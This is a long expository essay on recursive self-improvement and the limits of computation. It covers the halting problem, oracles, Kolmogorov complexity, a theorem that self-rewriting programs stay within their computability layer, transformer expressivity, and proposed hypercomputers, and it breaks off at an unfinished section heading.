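# Recursive self-improvement, the limits of computation and the measurement of intelligence

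## Background: self-improvement, computability and measures of intelligence

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system makes a better version of itself, which then does the same, with each version also better at improving. The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic account in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the first ultraintelligent machine, if people built it, would be a better designer than its makers and could design a machine better than itself. Its successor could do the same, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones.

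The definition measures the machine against "any man", so it sets a threshold that a machine passes only if it far surpasses the cleverest human at everything. That is enough for the first such machine, but the argument then moves on to better and better machines, and the definition cannot rank two machines that are both past the threshold. Describing an explosion requires a scale that extends beyond human intelligence. The explosion itself requires room for further improvement, and mathematicians have proved that there are questions no computer program can answer, however clever its designer.

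Companies disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement. According to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), some include any use of AI to help make better models, while others include only a fully autonomous loop. In late 2026 AI systems do much of the work of building AI, under human direction, and no developer has shown a system that builds its successor alone. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that it had not reached that point. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and reported in November. According to an Anthropic co-founder's summary, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

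### Turing machines

Alan Turing described the standard model of a computer in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), before electronic computers existed. He based it on a human "computer", which then meant a clerk who calculated by rote. In Turing's analysis, the clerk needs paper ruled into squares, a finite set of symbols and a finite number of states of mind, and can take in only a limited number of squares at a glance.

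A Turing machine is a simplified version of this clerk. It has an unlimited tape of squares, each blank or holding a single symbol, and it scans one square at a time. At any moment it is in one of finitely many conditions. A fixed table specifies what the machine does next for each combination of condition and scanned symbol. The machine may write or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, and change to another condition.

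Turing's first example prints 010101... without end, and four conditions are enough for it. In the first the machine prints 0 and moves right, in the next it only moves right, then it prints 1 and moves right, and then it moves right once more and returns to the start. (The blank squares in between are for rough work, which this machine happens not to need.)

A table like that is a piece of text, and Turing coded each table as a whole number. The table of the machine that prints 010101... becomes a number of 47 digits. He then described a *universal* machine, which has one fixed table of its own. When its tape begins with the coded table of any other machine, it works through that machine's steps and prints the same sequence. An ordinary computer is a universal machine except that its memory is finite. So a program is data that another program can read, copy and change, and a program can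 work on its own code only because of this.

A function or a yes-or-no question is *computable* if some Turing machine answers it correctly, in finite time, for every input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives a quick reason why not everything is computable. Programs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but Georg Cantor proved in 1874 that there are vastly more real numbers than whole numbers, so most real numbers have digits that no program prints. This argument shows only that uncomputable things exist, while the halting problem is a specific example that people care about.

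### The halting problem

The halting problem is the question of whether a given program, started on a given input, eventually stops or runs forever. Running the program will eventually show that it stops, if it does, but a program that is still running after a year might stop later or never.

No program answers the question correctly in all cases. Suppose one did, and call it H. Given the text of any program and any input, H always finishes, with the verdict "stops" or "runs forever", and the verdict is always right. Now write a second program, D, with H as one of its parts. D takes the text of a program p and uses H to find out what p does when its input is its own text. If the verdict is "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If the verdict is "runs forever", D stops. In short:

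D(p) stops exactly when p(p) runs forever.

This holds for every program p, including D. If p is D, then D(D) stops exactly when D(D) runs forever, which is a contradiction. The only assumption made in building D was that H exists, so H does not exist.

Turing's machines were supposed to print digits forever. He called a machine "circle-free" if it does so and "circular" if it prints only finitely many digits. Suppose some machine could sort the circular from the circle-free. One could then build another that goes through the whole numbers in order, tests whether each is the code of a circle-free machine, and, on finding the *n*th such code, computes the *n*th digit of that machine's sequence and writes it down. Each stage ends after finitely many steps, so the new machine is circle-free. But when it reaches its own code number, it must work out what digit it will write next before it can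 write that digit, so it loops forever and prints nothing more. That makes it circular, which is a contradiction, so the sorting machine cannot exist. Later authors restated this result in terms of whether a program stops.

This theorem shows only that no single program always finishes and answers the halting question correctly for every program. A program may still settle the question for many other programs, or for all programs of some restricted kind.

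### The Church–Turing thesis

Turing proved his result for Turing machines, and the *Church–Turing thesis* is the reason for applying it more widely. It is named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, who independently reached an equivalent definition of computability in the same year. In its original, mathematical form, the thesis is that a Turing machine can compute whatever a person can work out by a step-by-step method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a method consists of a finite number of exact instructions, produces the result in finitely many steps if followed without error, can in principle be carried out by a human with pencil and paper, and requires no insight or ingenuity.

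The thesis links an informal notion to a precise one, so many logicians doubt that anyone could prove it in the strict sense. Turing himself thought that all arguments for it come down to appeals to intuition. The case for it is nevertheless strong. In *The Church-Turing Thesis*, Copeland and Shagrir (2019) point to four definitions of computability from 1936 that look quite different but pick out exactly the same functions. No one has found a counterexample since, despite continued attempts.

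The *physical* form of the thesis is a different and much less secure claim. The version that matters most here is that a Turing machine could compute every function that any physical computing device computes. Turing's analysis of a clerk doesn't guarantee this, because a device could exploit a physical process that no clerk could imitate step by step. Copeland and Shagrir find no evidence that the actual universe contains such a process, but they think it premature to rule one out. Building such a device would not refute the mathematical thesis, because the device would not be following a step-by-step method in the relevant sense.

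The distinction matters for self-improvement because a program that rewrites its own code is still a program, so the mathematical results apply to it. If a system redesigns its own hardware, its limits depend on physics and are an empirical question. Computing a function that no Turing machine can compute is called hypercomputation.

### Oracles and layers

One can study what a machine more powerful than a Turing machine could do without claiming that anyone could build it. In work published in 1939, Turing introduced the *oracle*, an imagined device that is attached to an ordinary machine and answers every question of one kind in a single step. The definition does not specify how the device works. A machine with an oracle for the halting problem could decide whether any given ordinary program stops by consulting the oracle.

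The proof about H and D also applies to programs that can consult the halting oracle. If one of these programs could decide, for every such program, whether it halts, a suitable D could consult it and do the opposite, which gives the same contradiction. Deciding whether oracle programs halt therefore takes a stronger oracle. Programs that use the stronger oracle can't decide their own halting problem either, so the sequence of oracles never ends. A *computability layer* is everything that a machine can decide with the help of a given oracle. The lowest layer needs no oracle, and as far as anyone knows, every computer ever built belongs to it.

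### Gödel's incompleteness theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules precise enough that a program can check any proof in it. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that one such system, if it is consistent, contains arithmetical statements that it neither proves nor refutes. According to an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Turing's analysis of mechanical procedure let Gödel extend the result to every consistent formal system containing a certain amount of arithmetic. Much the same conclusion follows from the halting problem. Suppose a system proves only true statements and proves, for every program, either that it stops or that it runs forever. A program could then decide the halting problem by generating the system's proofs one after another until it found the one that settled the case. No program can do that, so the system must leave some cases open. These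 all involve programs that run forever, because if a program stops, writing out its run proves that it does. By a companion theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. This creates a difficulty for any machine that must prove its successor's reasoning sound before handing over to it.

### Kolmogorov complexity

Several attempts to define intelligence mathematically rely on a measure of how simple a thing is. The Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov proposed such a measure in the 1960s, as did Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin independently. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of symbols is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. For a universal machine U and a string x,

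K(x) = the smallest length of any program p for which U(p) = x.

A short string can be more complex than a long one. A record of a thousand coin tosses, written as zeros and ones, is much shorter than "01" repeated until it fills a million places. But the Python line `print("01"*500000)` produces the long string in only 18 characters, or 144 bits, and the coin tosses almost certainly have no such short program. There are 2^1000 possible records and fewer than 2^990 programs shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one record in a thousand has a program under 990 bits. The record is therefore very probably about seven times as complex as the long string.

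K(x) depends on the choice of programming language. A program in one language will run in another with a translator in front of it, so switching languages changes K(x) by at most a fixed number of bits, the same for all strings. This hardly matters for very long strings, but for short ones the fixed number can be larger than K(x) itself. A measure of intelligence based on K has the same problem.

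K is also uncomputable. Suppose a program could compute K(x) for every x. A slightly longer program could then go through all strings in order and print the first one with complexity above some number N. This longer program contains only the original code, a few extra lines and the digits of N, which together take far fewer than N bits when N is large enough. But no program shorter than N bits can print that string, so a program that computes K cannot exist. Any program that prints a string gives an upper bound on the string's complexity, but the difficulty is showing that no shorter program prints it.

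### Computability and complexity

"Complexity" also has a second meaning, which has little to do with program length. *Computational* complexity is how much time and memory it takes to solve a problem. A problem is computable if a machine could solve it given unlimited time and memory.

A problem in elementary logic illustrates a barrier of complexity. The problem is to decide whether a formula built from statements joined by "and", "or" and "not" is true in every case, whichever of the statements are true or false. The truth-table method checks every combination. It always finishes and gives the right answer, so the question is computable. But *n* statements give 2^*n* combinations. With 10 statements there are 1,024, which a person could check by hand in a day or so. With 300 there are about 2 × 10^90, well above the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Other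 methods are much faster on many formulas that come up in practice. No known method avoids this kind of growth on all formulas, but nobody has proved that none exists.

The halting problem is a barrier of computability, and no supply of time or memory gets a machine past it.

Improvement affects the two barriers quite differently. With truth tables, a computer twice as fast can handle one more statement in the same time, and a computer a thousand times as fast can handle about ten more. A cleverer method may gain far more. So a system that improves its hardware and methods will probably be able to solve more and more logic problems. But neither faster hardware nor better methods would let an ordinary program decide the halting problem. Claims that a self-improving AI would have "no limits" tend not to distinguish the two barriers, and they are much more plausible about time and memory than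 about computability.

### Three ways to outrun a measure

If a system does improve over many generations, observers will want to know by how much. The measure they use can fail in three ways.

An exam cannot separate two candidates who both answer every question correctly. AI researchers use the term *saturation* for when the best systems score so high that a test no longer tells them apart. Examiners can fix this by writing a harder exam, without changing what they set out to measure. This works only as long as someone can write harder questions and check the answers, which may be difficult if the candidates are cleverer than the examiners.

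A score can also keep rising after its unit has lost its meaning. Early intelligence tests gave children a "mental age". A child who did as well as the average ten-year-old had a mental age of ten, regardless of actual age. This makes sense for children, but average performance does not keep rising throughout adult life, so a mental age of sixty corresponds to no particular level of ability. Any unit defined by human performance can have this problem beyond the range of that performance. Adding harder questions does not help, because the higher scores would still not refer to anything.

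A measure fails most deeply when the concept behind it no longer orders the systems. The concept may put them all in the same class. By Good's definition, the first ultraintelligent machine and its hundredth descendant are both simply ultraintelligent. The concept may also combine abilities that usually occur together in people but separately in machines. If one system proves harder theorems and another learns unfamiliar games faster, the ordinary notion of intelligence does not settle which is more intelligent. Averaging the two abilities would produce a ranking, but it would depend on the weights somebody chose.

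These failures can look alike from outside, since each comes with headlines reporting that machines have surpassed a measure. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would fix them. If a harder edition of the same test separates the systems again, the old questions were just too easy. If the scores still differ but nobody can explain what a ten-point difference means, the problem is the unit. If people who agree on every fact about two systems still cannot say which should score higher, a new edition of the test will not help.

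## Why a program that rewrites itself stays within the same limits of computability

A self-improving program can change everything about how it works, including the part that makes the changes. No ordinary program decides the halting problem, and Lu (2026) proved in *The Computational Boundary of Inference* (now titled *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*) that repeated rewriting cannot produce a program that does unless the system gets the right kind of outside help. Lu draws on results that logicians have had for decades, but newly applies them to systems that also rewrite their own method of improvement, and carefully describes which outside help would matter.

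### One machine for every rewrite

Lu's theorem applies to what the paper calls an *effective revision system*. The system's *state* at any moment is a single finite text containing the solver that answers questions, the system's memory, the trainer that adjusts the solver, the evaluator that scores possible changes and the improver that proposes them. The system may rewrite any of these. "Effective" means that a single program, possibly using an oracle A, can set up the starting state for a given input, compute each next state from the current one, carry out the evaluations, and read off the final answer when there is one.

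Write C(A) for the problems in the computability layer of A. For an ordinary computer, which has no oracle, this is the lowest layer. The *uniform simulation theorem* is then:

If an effective revision system over A decides a problem D, then D is in C(A).

The proof builds one machine, M, with a table that never changes. Given an input x, M writes the system's starting state on its tape. It then acts as an interpreter, like Turing's universal machine. It carries out the instructions in the current state to produce the next state, which it writes over the old one. If the improver has just rewritten itself, the new improver is only different text on M's tape, and M runs it in the same way. The same goes for a new evaluator or a new programming language. After each step, M checks whether the system has delivered its answer and, if so, prints it. By assumption, the system delivers the right answer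 for every x after finitely many steps, so M, an ordinary machine with oracle A, does too.

The halting problem for machines with oracle A is not in C(A), by the argument about H and D in the background section. So no effective revision system over A decides it, however many times it rewrites itself.

Every version of a program is a program, but that alone doesn't prove that a program that rewrites itself stays within the same limits of computability. For example, there is an endless list of programs in which the *j*th one always answers "yes" if the *j*th Turing machine stops and always answers "no" if it doesn't. Each program on the list is trivial, but anyone who had the whole list could solve the halting problem by running the *j*th program. No program can compute which trivial program belongs at each position. A self-improving system can't produce this list, because one program has to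 generate all of its versions from the starting state, and the theorem depends on that condition.

The limit is easier to see in a system that may answer "don't know". *Static analysis* tools, which examine a program's code without running it, already prove that some programs stop. *What are the limits of superintelligence?*, a forum essay on self-improvement, points out that allowing this answer makes it possible to write a series of better and better halting detectors. Suppose S is a detector that never gives a wrong verdict and may rewrite itself for any length of time before giving one. A program can then submit its own text to S, wait for the verdict and, like D, do the opposite. Either verdict would be wrong, so S never gives one, and the program waits forever.

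Anyone who trusts S can therefore conclude that this program runs forever, even though S will never give that answer. An engineer could add the missing answer by hand, but the improved system would fail on a different program. If the engineer's procedure for finding such programs were part of S from the start, this enlarged S would still fail on a program that submits itself to it.

(There is nothing exotic about a program that has access to its own text. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, construct self-modifying programs that simulate their own code. They do it with Kleene's second recursion theorem, a standard result about ordinary programs.)

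### Improvement inside a layer

Lu warns repeatedly against reading the theorem as a limit on practical improvement. In one of the paper's examples, an agent stores the answers it has worked out and looks them up when the same questions return, using a slow general solver for the rest. The store can grow without end, and so can the range of questions the agent answers quickly. Given unlimited time, every version of the agent decides the same problems as the original, but the later versions would be much more useful to people who have to wait for answers.

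The theorem also has no bearing on how much of AI research a system could take over, because a system's autonomy is separate from its layer. An agent that designs its successors without human help, and keeps improving how it designs them, may stay in one layer. Even a program that nobody has changed can move to a higher layer if it gains access to a stronger source of answers.

A critic could fairly say that the result is elementary and depends mostly on the premise that one program could in principle carry out everything the system does. This premise is hard to dispute for software on digital hardware. It is much less obvious for a system that runs experiments, consults people and builds new devices, so the interesting cases are those where something enters the system from outside.

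### Data and answers from outside

A system that trains on data from the world receives information it did not have before. A finite amount of data doesn't take it to a higher layer, because some program has the same data written into its code and needs no outside source.

Suppose somebody gave the system a correct table of which programs of up to 100 bits stop. There are fewer than 2^101 of these programs, so the table would be finite, though enormous. The system could use it to answer halting questions that it might never have settled alone. But an ordinary program containing the same table could answer them too, and it would be as hard as before to tell whether longer programs stop. This argument shows only that such an ordinary program exists. Finding it without being given the table might be hopeless, so the table could be very useful in practice.

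The earlier version of Lu's paper treated training as the main practical way for a system to absorb outside guidance and so reach a higher layer, though it didn't claim that any actual training run does this. The current version includes the proof about finite data and concludes that ordinary digital training doesn't establish that a system has moved to a higher layer. The later position is sounder, because training data are finite and the trained model is a finite file.

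An unlimited source can take a system outside its layer. Let E be a source that answers every question of some kind, and suppose that no machine in the system's layer could compute its answers. An agent that passes questions on to E can then decide a problem outside that layer without any change to its code. The extra power comes from E, not from self-improvement. If E is computable, M can work out the answers for itself, so access to E does not add to the problems it can decide.

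It would also be hard to know that a source of answers was uncomputable. An ordinary program could reproduce any finite record of the source's answers by storing the record in its code and answering "no" to every other question, so no finite number of tests could establish that the source is beyond computation. That would require independent knowledge of how the source works, which is the difficulty with the physical devices that some people have proposed as oracles.

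Lu applies this accounting to existing systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent from 2025, edits its own code, tests the results on benchmarks and keeps an archive of variants. Its code and archive are part of the state, while the language model it calls and the test results are outside resources. If a program could in principle replace those resources, the theorem applies to the whole system, no matter what the archive comes to contain.

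People can also supply information that the system lacks, which has little to do with computability. If someone has privately chosen one of two goals, and nothing the system can observe depends on the choice, the system cannot work out the choice by any amount of computing, but it can learn it from one truthful message. A system may therefore need human input even for a task that is trivial to compute, and this need is not evidence that humans can solve the halting problem.

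### Random numbers

Randomness looks like a more promising way past these limits. There are no more programs than whole numbers, so an endless record of fair coin tosses will, with probability one, be a sequence that no program prints. A machine with a coin can therefore print an uncomputable sequence by copying down the tosses.

In *Computability by Probabilistic Machines* (1956), de Leeuw, Moore, Shannon and Shapiro asked whether a machine that tosses coins can do anything useful that an ordinary one can't. They considered machines that list the members of a set, in any order and perhaps without end. They counted a coin-tossing machine as able to list a set if it has a nonzero chance of printing all the members and nothing else. They proved that if the coin is fair, any set that such a machine can list can also be listed by an ordinary machine.

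Suppose the coin-tossing machine has only a one-in-a-million chance of printing exactly S. By probability theory, some finite run of opening tosses raises that chance above one half. An ordinary program can have those tosses built in and then work through every possible continuation: the two that are one toss long, the four that are two tosses long, and so on. It prints an item once the continuations in which the machine has printed that item have a total probability of more than one half. Every member of S eventually passes this test, and nothing else does, so the program lists S without a coin.

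The result for listing also holds for deciding. A machine that decides a problem can list all the inputs whose answer is "yes" and all those whose answer is "no". If an ordinary program can produce both lists, it can decide any input by waiting to see which list that input appears on.

In *Computability and Probabilistic machines*, a set of slides on the theorem, Phillips calls the conclusion apparent nonsense because a fair coin almost certainly produces an uncomputable sequence. The conclusion and the fact about the coin are both true. The machine that copies the tosses almost certainly prints an uncomputable sequence, but the chance that it prints any particular sequence named beforehand is zero, and on a second run it would print a different one. To decide the halting problem, a machine has to produce one specific set of answers, and coin tosses give it no way to select that set.

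The theorem holds for a fair coin, or one with any other computable bias, but it fails if the probability p of heads is an uncomputable number. The coin's bias then acts as an oracle, because the machine can estimate the digits of p from longer and longer runs of tosses and so list sets that no ordinary machine lists.

The simulation is extremely slow, since each toss doubles the number of continuations. The 1956 paper makes no claim about speed, and random numbers may still be useful to a system in practice.

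### Revision that never ends

So far the system has had to finish. Suppose that it may instead go on revising its answer forever, provided that it changes its mind only finitely many times about each question. A very simple program then gets every halting question right in the end. Asked about a program e, it runs e and at every step t announces a current answer:

g(e, t) = 1 ("stops") if e has stopped within t steps, and 0 ("does not stop") otherwise.

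If e runs forever, the answer is 0 throughout, which is correct. If e stops, the answer changes once from 0 to 1 and stays there. But we can't tell from a 0 alone whether it is final.

One Turing machine with only five states and two symbols, started on a blank tape, runs for 47,176,870 steps and then stops. For this machine, the program above would show "does not stop" through step 47,176,869 and only then show the correct answer. A rule such as "accept the answer once it has stayed the same for a million steps" would give the wrong verdict. Any other fixed waiting period fails for some machine, because some machines run longer than that before they stop.

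In 2024 an online collaboration proved that any five-condition, two-symbol machine started on a blank tape either stops within 47,176,870 steps or runs forever. A similar limit exists for every size of machine, but no program can compute it from the size, because one could then decide the halting problem by running a machine for that many steps and seeing whether it stopped.

More generally, Lu states that if a program can work out, for each input, a stage at which the current answer is correct, then the problem was already in the original layer. It follows that no single program can find, for every revision process that is sure to settle and every input, a stage after which the answer won't change again. This holds even for processes that change each answer at most once.

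Since around 1960, logicians have known exactly which problems a program can solve by endlessly revising its answers. By the *limit lemma*, a program with oracle A can get a problem right in the limit if and only if a machine with the halting oracle for A can decide it.

Suppose first that the answers eventually settle. After each stage, a machine with the halting oracle can check whether a program that searches for a later change would ever stop. If the oracle's answer is "no", the current answer is final. Conversely, suppose a machine decides the problem by consulting the halting oracle. A program without the oracle can repeat the whole calculation with the guesses g(e, t) in place of the oracle's answers, using later guesses each time. The original calculation consults the oracle only finitely many times, so at some point all of those guesses are right, and from then on the result is too.

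Endless revision therefore reaches only one layer up. Revising a process that itself only settles in the limit reaches two layers up, and Lu proves the same pattern for any fixed number of nested limits. Nested limits are different from the "meta-levels" of an AI system, where one component improves another that improves a third. Even a thousand such levels, if each finishes its work, form a single finite calculation that M can carry out.

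Whether being right in the limit should count as solving a problem depends on what the answer is for. Scientists revise theories without any guarantee that the current one is final, and a correct theory is useful even if nobody can certify it. But someone who needs to know now whether a program will stop can't get a reliable answer from g. Self-improvement does not create the ability to be right in the limit, since the program that computes g is a few lines long and never rewrites itself.

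### Lu's experiments on when to stop

Knowing when to stop is also a practical problem, and Lu tested it on small learning tasks. A learner had to discover a hidden rule by querying a teacher that always answered correctly, and had to decide when it no longer needed the teacher. Each input was a string of 8, 12 or 16 bits. The rule selected some of the positions, and the answer was 1 if those positions held an odd number of ones. In one version, nine-tenths of the inputs came from a particular quarter of the possible strings, and the rest could be any string.

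One learner stopped consulting the teacher once its predictions on a set of practice inputs had stayed the same at two checks in a row. It stopped in nearly all of the 600 trials, and in 32 percent of them it was then wrong on more than 2 percent of inputs. Its predictions had settled because it had seen too few of the rarer strings. A second learner stopped only after answering 252 fresh questions correctly. Its error rate after stopping was never above 2 percent, but it used more than 1,000 of the teacher's answers on average, and in 12 percent of trials it never stopped. A third learner used the known form of the rule to choose one question per bit, so that the answers determined the rule completely. It needed 12 questions on average and never made a mistake.

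The third learner could be certain because Lu had specified the kind of rule in advance, information it could not have obtained from its own predictions. When the inputs were drawn evenly from all strings, the first learner's method failed in fewer than 1 percent of trials, so a stopping rule without a guarantee can still work well in easy conditions.

In a second experiment, a program revised its own list of questions from one task to the next. There are 2^*d* possible rules for strings of *d* bits, and a yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of candidates, so no learner can be sure to identify the rule in fewer than *d* questions. The self-revising program always used exactly *d*. Its revisions could only make it ask the more informative questions earlier. Both experiments used toy problems and no language model, and they ran in under six seconds in total. They illustrate the theory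 but provide no evidence about how large AI systems behave.

### What language models can compute

Present AI systems operate below the Turing limit. Almost all large language models are *transformers*, neural networks that read a text as a series of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and produce the next token. To produce one token, the model passes the text once through a fixed number of layers. Each layer does many calculations in parallel, but the number of successive stages does not grow with the length of the text.

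Theorists compare a single pass with circuits that also have a fixed number of stages. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the results. If the precision of the model's numbers grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length, one pass can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve with "and", "or", "not" and "majority" gates, where a majority gate outputs 1 if most of its inputs are 1. If the precision doesn't grow, one pass can solve only problems in AC⁰, the smaller class without majority gates.

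A standard example of a problem that one pass seems unable to solve is whether a network of one-way links has a path from one point to another. The natural method follows the links one after another, and larger networks may need more steps than the model has layers. *Let Me Think!* (2025) takes the TC⁰ result as evidence that one pass can't solve the problem directly. This isn't a proof, since nobody has shown that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time (a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length). Still, one pass is certainly far weaker than a Turing machine, because every problem in TC⁰ needs only a tiny amount of working memory and some computable problems provably need more.

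A transformer can perform more successive operations when it writes intermediate steps before it answers, a practice known as *chain of thought*. Every token it writes becomes part of the text it reads on the next pass, so the output serves as memory. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) explains that the number of successive operations depends only on the layers when there are no written steps, while T written steps raise it to about T. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how the computational power of an idealised transformer depends on the number of steps.

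| Written steps, for an input of length n | What the model can decide |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC⁰ |
| about log n | little or nothing more |
| about n | everything a machine with a fixed, finite memory can decide in one reading of the input; nothing that needs much more than n² steps |
| a fixed power of n | exactly the problems in P |
| no limit | everything a Turing machine can decide |

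In the proofs, the transformer simulates a Turing machine. For each step, it writes down the symbol the machine wrote and the direction the machine moved. It doesn't store the tape, so it must reconstruct the symbol on the current square from this record. If the machine starts on square 0 and moves right, right and left, the moves add up to 1, so the machine is now on square 1. It was last there at its second step, so it now reads the symbol it wrote then. A transformer can add up the moves and look back for the symbol in a single pass, so each step of the Turing machine takes a fixed number of tokens.

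These theorems show what some setting of the model's weights could do, but not that training finds that setting. Most of the earlier proofs also used *hard attention*, an idealisation in which the model attends only to the positions with the highest relevance score, whereas real models use *softmax attention*, which spreads some weight over every position. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* that softmax transformers with chain of thought can compute whatever a Turing machine can, provided that the model has access to the relative positions of tokens. Their result holds for "length-generalizable" transformers. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) explains that this means an idealised learner shown all the examples up to some length would arrive at the right rule for every length. This brings the theory closer to training, though the learner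 is still idealised.

*A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) credits Li and Wang with the first proof that a transformer can match a Turing machine with constant numerical precision. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reviews models that pass their internal results through the same layers repeatedly instead of writing them out. For the same number of rounds, these models can do every deterministic computation that models using written steps can, and with only about log n rounds they can do strictly more.

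All the proofs of full Turing power assume unlimited room for the written steps, but actual models have a limited context window. Kolaitis and Sengupta give the example of 256,000 tokens. Lu adds that the proofs also assume the model follows every rule of the simulated machine without error, so they don't show that any given deployed model is universal. The uniform simulation theorem requires only that an ordinary computer can run the model.

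A self-improving language model would therefore have considerable room to improve. It could write longer chains of steps, attach an external memory, make fewer errors over long calculations or redesign its own layers, and each of these changes could let it solve problems it could not solve before. With unlimited memory and no errors, it would reach the last row of the table. Further rewriting could make it faster but would not extend the range of problems it could solve.

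## Proposed machines beyond the Turing limit, and arguments that rank minds by computability

A self-improving system that designs its own hardware could get past the Turing limit only if physics allows a device that computes something no Turing machine can. Several people have described such devices on paper, but nobody has built one. Each design relies on some physical process to do the uncomputable part of the work, so its prospects depend on whether the process could happen. (Tien Kieu's proposal uses a quantum process, and the next section covers it.)

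### Neural networks with exact weights

In the 1990s the computer scientist Hava Siegelmann studied networks of simple artificial neurons in which the strength of a connection, its *weight*, may be any real number, with infinitely many digits. If all the weights are fractions, such a network computes only what a Turing machine can. But suppose one weight is the number between 0 and 1 whose *n*th binary digit is 1 if the *n*th program stops and 0 if it doesn't. Doubling a binary number moves its digits one place to the left, so the first digit ends up in front of the point, where the network can detect it and remove it. To find out whether program 500 stops, the network does this 500 times. (Siegelmann's coding is a little more elaborate, because her neurons can't switch abruptly.)

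The design assumes an exact weight and noise-free neurons. Each doubling also doubles any error, so reading the 140th digit requires a weight correct to about one part in 10^42. This is like knowing the width of the observable universe to within the width of a proton. A network with only 140 reliable digits would still not exceed the Turing limit, since an ordinary program can store 140 digits.

The American logician Martin Davis objected that the network outputs only what somebody put in. In *Precision and Turing-computability*, a mailing-list message from 2002, he objected to the subtitle of Siegelmann's book, *Beyond the Turing Limit*. José Félix Costa had defended her on the same list, pointing out that the inputs to her networks are finite and ordinary, though he did not claim that anyone could build one. He was defending the result that, in polynomial time, the networks solve exactly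 the problems in a class called P/poly. These are the problems that a machine can solve in polynomial time with a hint, which must be fairly short and may depend only on the length of the input. The hint can be uncomputable, so the class includes some uncomputable problems.

Costa is right about the mathematics, but his defence only moves the uncomputable information from the input to the weights. Someone would still have to set a weight to the number that encodes the halting answers. A weight picked at random would almost certainly be uncomputable, but, as with coin tosses, nothing would make it the right number.

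### Accelerating machines

An *accelerating* machine, or Zeno machine, takes one second for its first step, half a second for the second, a quarter for the third, and so on, so it completes infinitely many steps in two seconds. To decide whether a program stops, it simulates the program and changes a marker from 0 to 1 if the program stops. An observer reads the marker after two seconds. The previous section described a simple program that eventually gives the right answer to every halting question, although nobody can tell when its answer is final. An accelerating machine would complete all of that program's revisions within two seconds, so its answer would then be final.

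The marker is readable because it changes at most once. If the machine flipped it at every step, the machine's description would not determine what the marker shows after two seconds.

The physical assumption is that steps can be arbitrarily short. Light could travel only about half a nanometre, the width of a few atoms, during the 60th step. The 145th step would have to be shorter than the Planck time, about 5 × 10^-44 seconds, and physicists don't expect their present theories to hold at that scale.

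In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers quotes an argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky in which self-improving AI accelerates in the same way. Chalmers calls this the "speed explosion". The argument assumes that computing speed doubles after every two years of work, and that AIs now do the work. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. Taken literally, this fits infinitely many years of thought into four calendar years, and the AIs would form an accelerating machine. In practice, the doubling would stop after finitely many steps, when the hardware reached a physical limit.

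### Computers that orbit a black hole

General relativity might let an observer see the result of an infinitely long computation without any machine speeding up. *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times* (Etesi and Németi, 2002) describes a design that uses a rotating black hole. A *Malament–Hogarth spacetime* contains a path along which a clock would run forever, and an event whose past contains the whole path. An observer can reach that event after a finite time on their own clock. If a computer follows the endless path, light it sends at any moment can reach the observer by the time they arrive at the event.

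In suitable units, a black hole with mass *m* and rotation *a*, where *a* is less than *m*, has two horizons, at radii

r = m ± √(m² − a²).

The computer follows a stable circular orbit around the black hole and simulates a program, sending a coded flash of light if the program stops. The traveller falls in and reaches the inner horizon in a finite time. He sees the flash by then if the program ever stops, so if he has seen none, he concludes that the program runs forever. Both are in free fall, so neither has to undergo unlimited acceleration. A suitable path also avoids the ring-shaped singularity inside, so the traveller can survive.

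The design fails if the black hole doesn't rotate. If *a* is zero, the inner radius is zero too, and the traveller hits the singularity before the later signals can reach him.

Etesi and Németi also considered stray light that looks like the signal. The traveller carries a copy of the program, uses a flash's arrival time to work out which step it would refer to, and repeats the calculation up to that step. He expects only finitely many false alarms in a finite journey, so he can check them all.

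This proposal assumes much more than the existence of rotating black holes, which astronomers accept. The computer needs unlimited memory and energy, and it must work forever beside a black hole that also lasts forever, although most physicists expect black holes to evaporate. The signals from its endless future arrive crowded together at ever higher energies, and many physicists think such radiation would make the inner horizon unstable.

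A more general difficulty is that Malament–Hogarth spacetimes are never *globally hyperbolic*. As *Note on a reformulation of the strong cosmic censor conjecture* explains, this means that a complete description of the world at one time does not determine everything that happens at other times. Roger Penrose's strong cosmic censorship conjecture, in its usual form, states that physically realistic spacetimes are globally hyperbolic. If that is true, no realistic spacetime contains the event that the traveller has to reach. According to *A proof of the Geroch-Horowitz-Penrose formulation of the strong cosmic censor conjecture* (2012), a computer based on classical physics can exceed the Turing limit if and only if the corresponding gravitational computer sits in a Malament–Hogarth spacetime.

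Even this device could not compute every function. Etesi and Németi point out that anyone who designs a thought experiment must describe it in finitely many sentences, so Cantor's counting argument applies to designs as it does to programs.

### Computers that send messages to their own past

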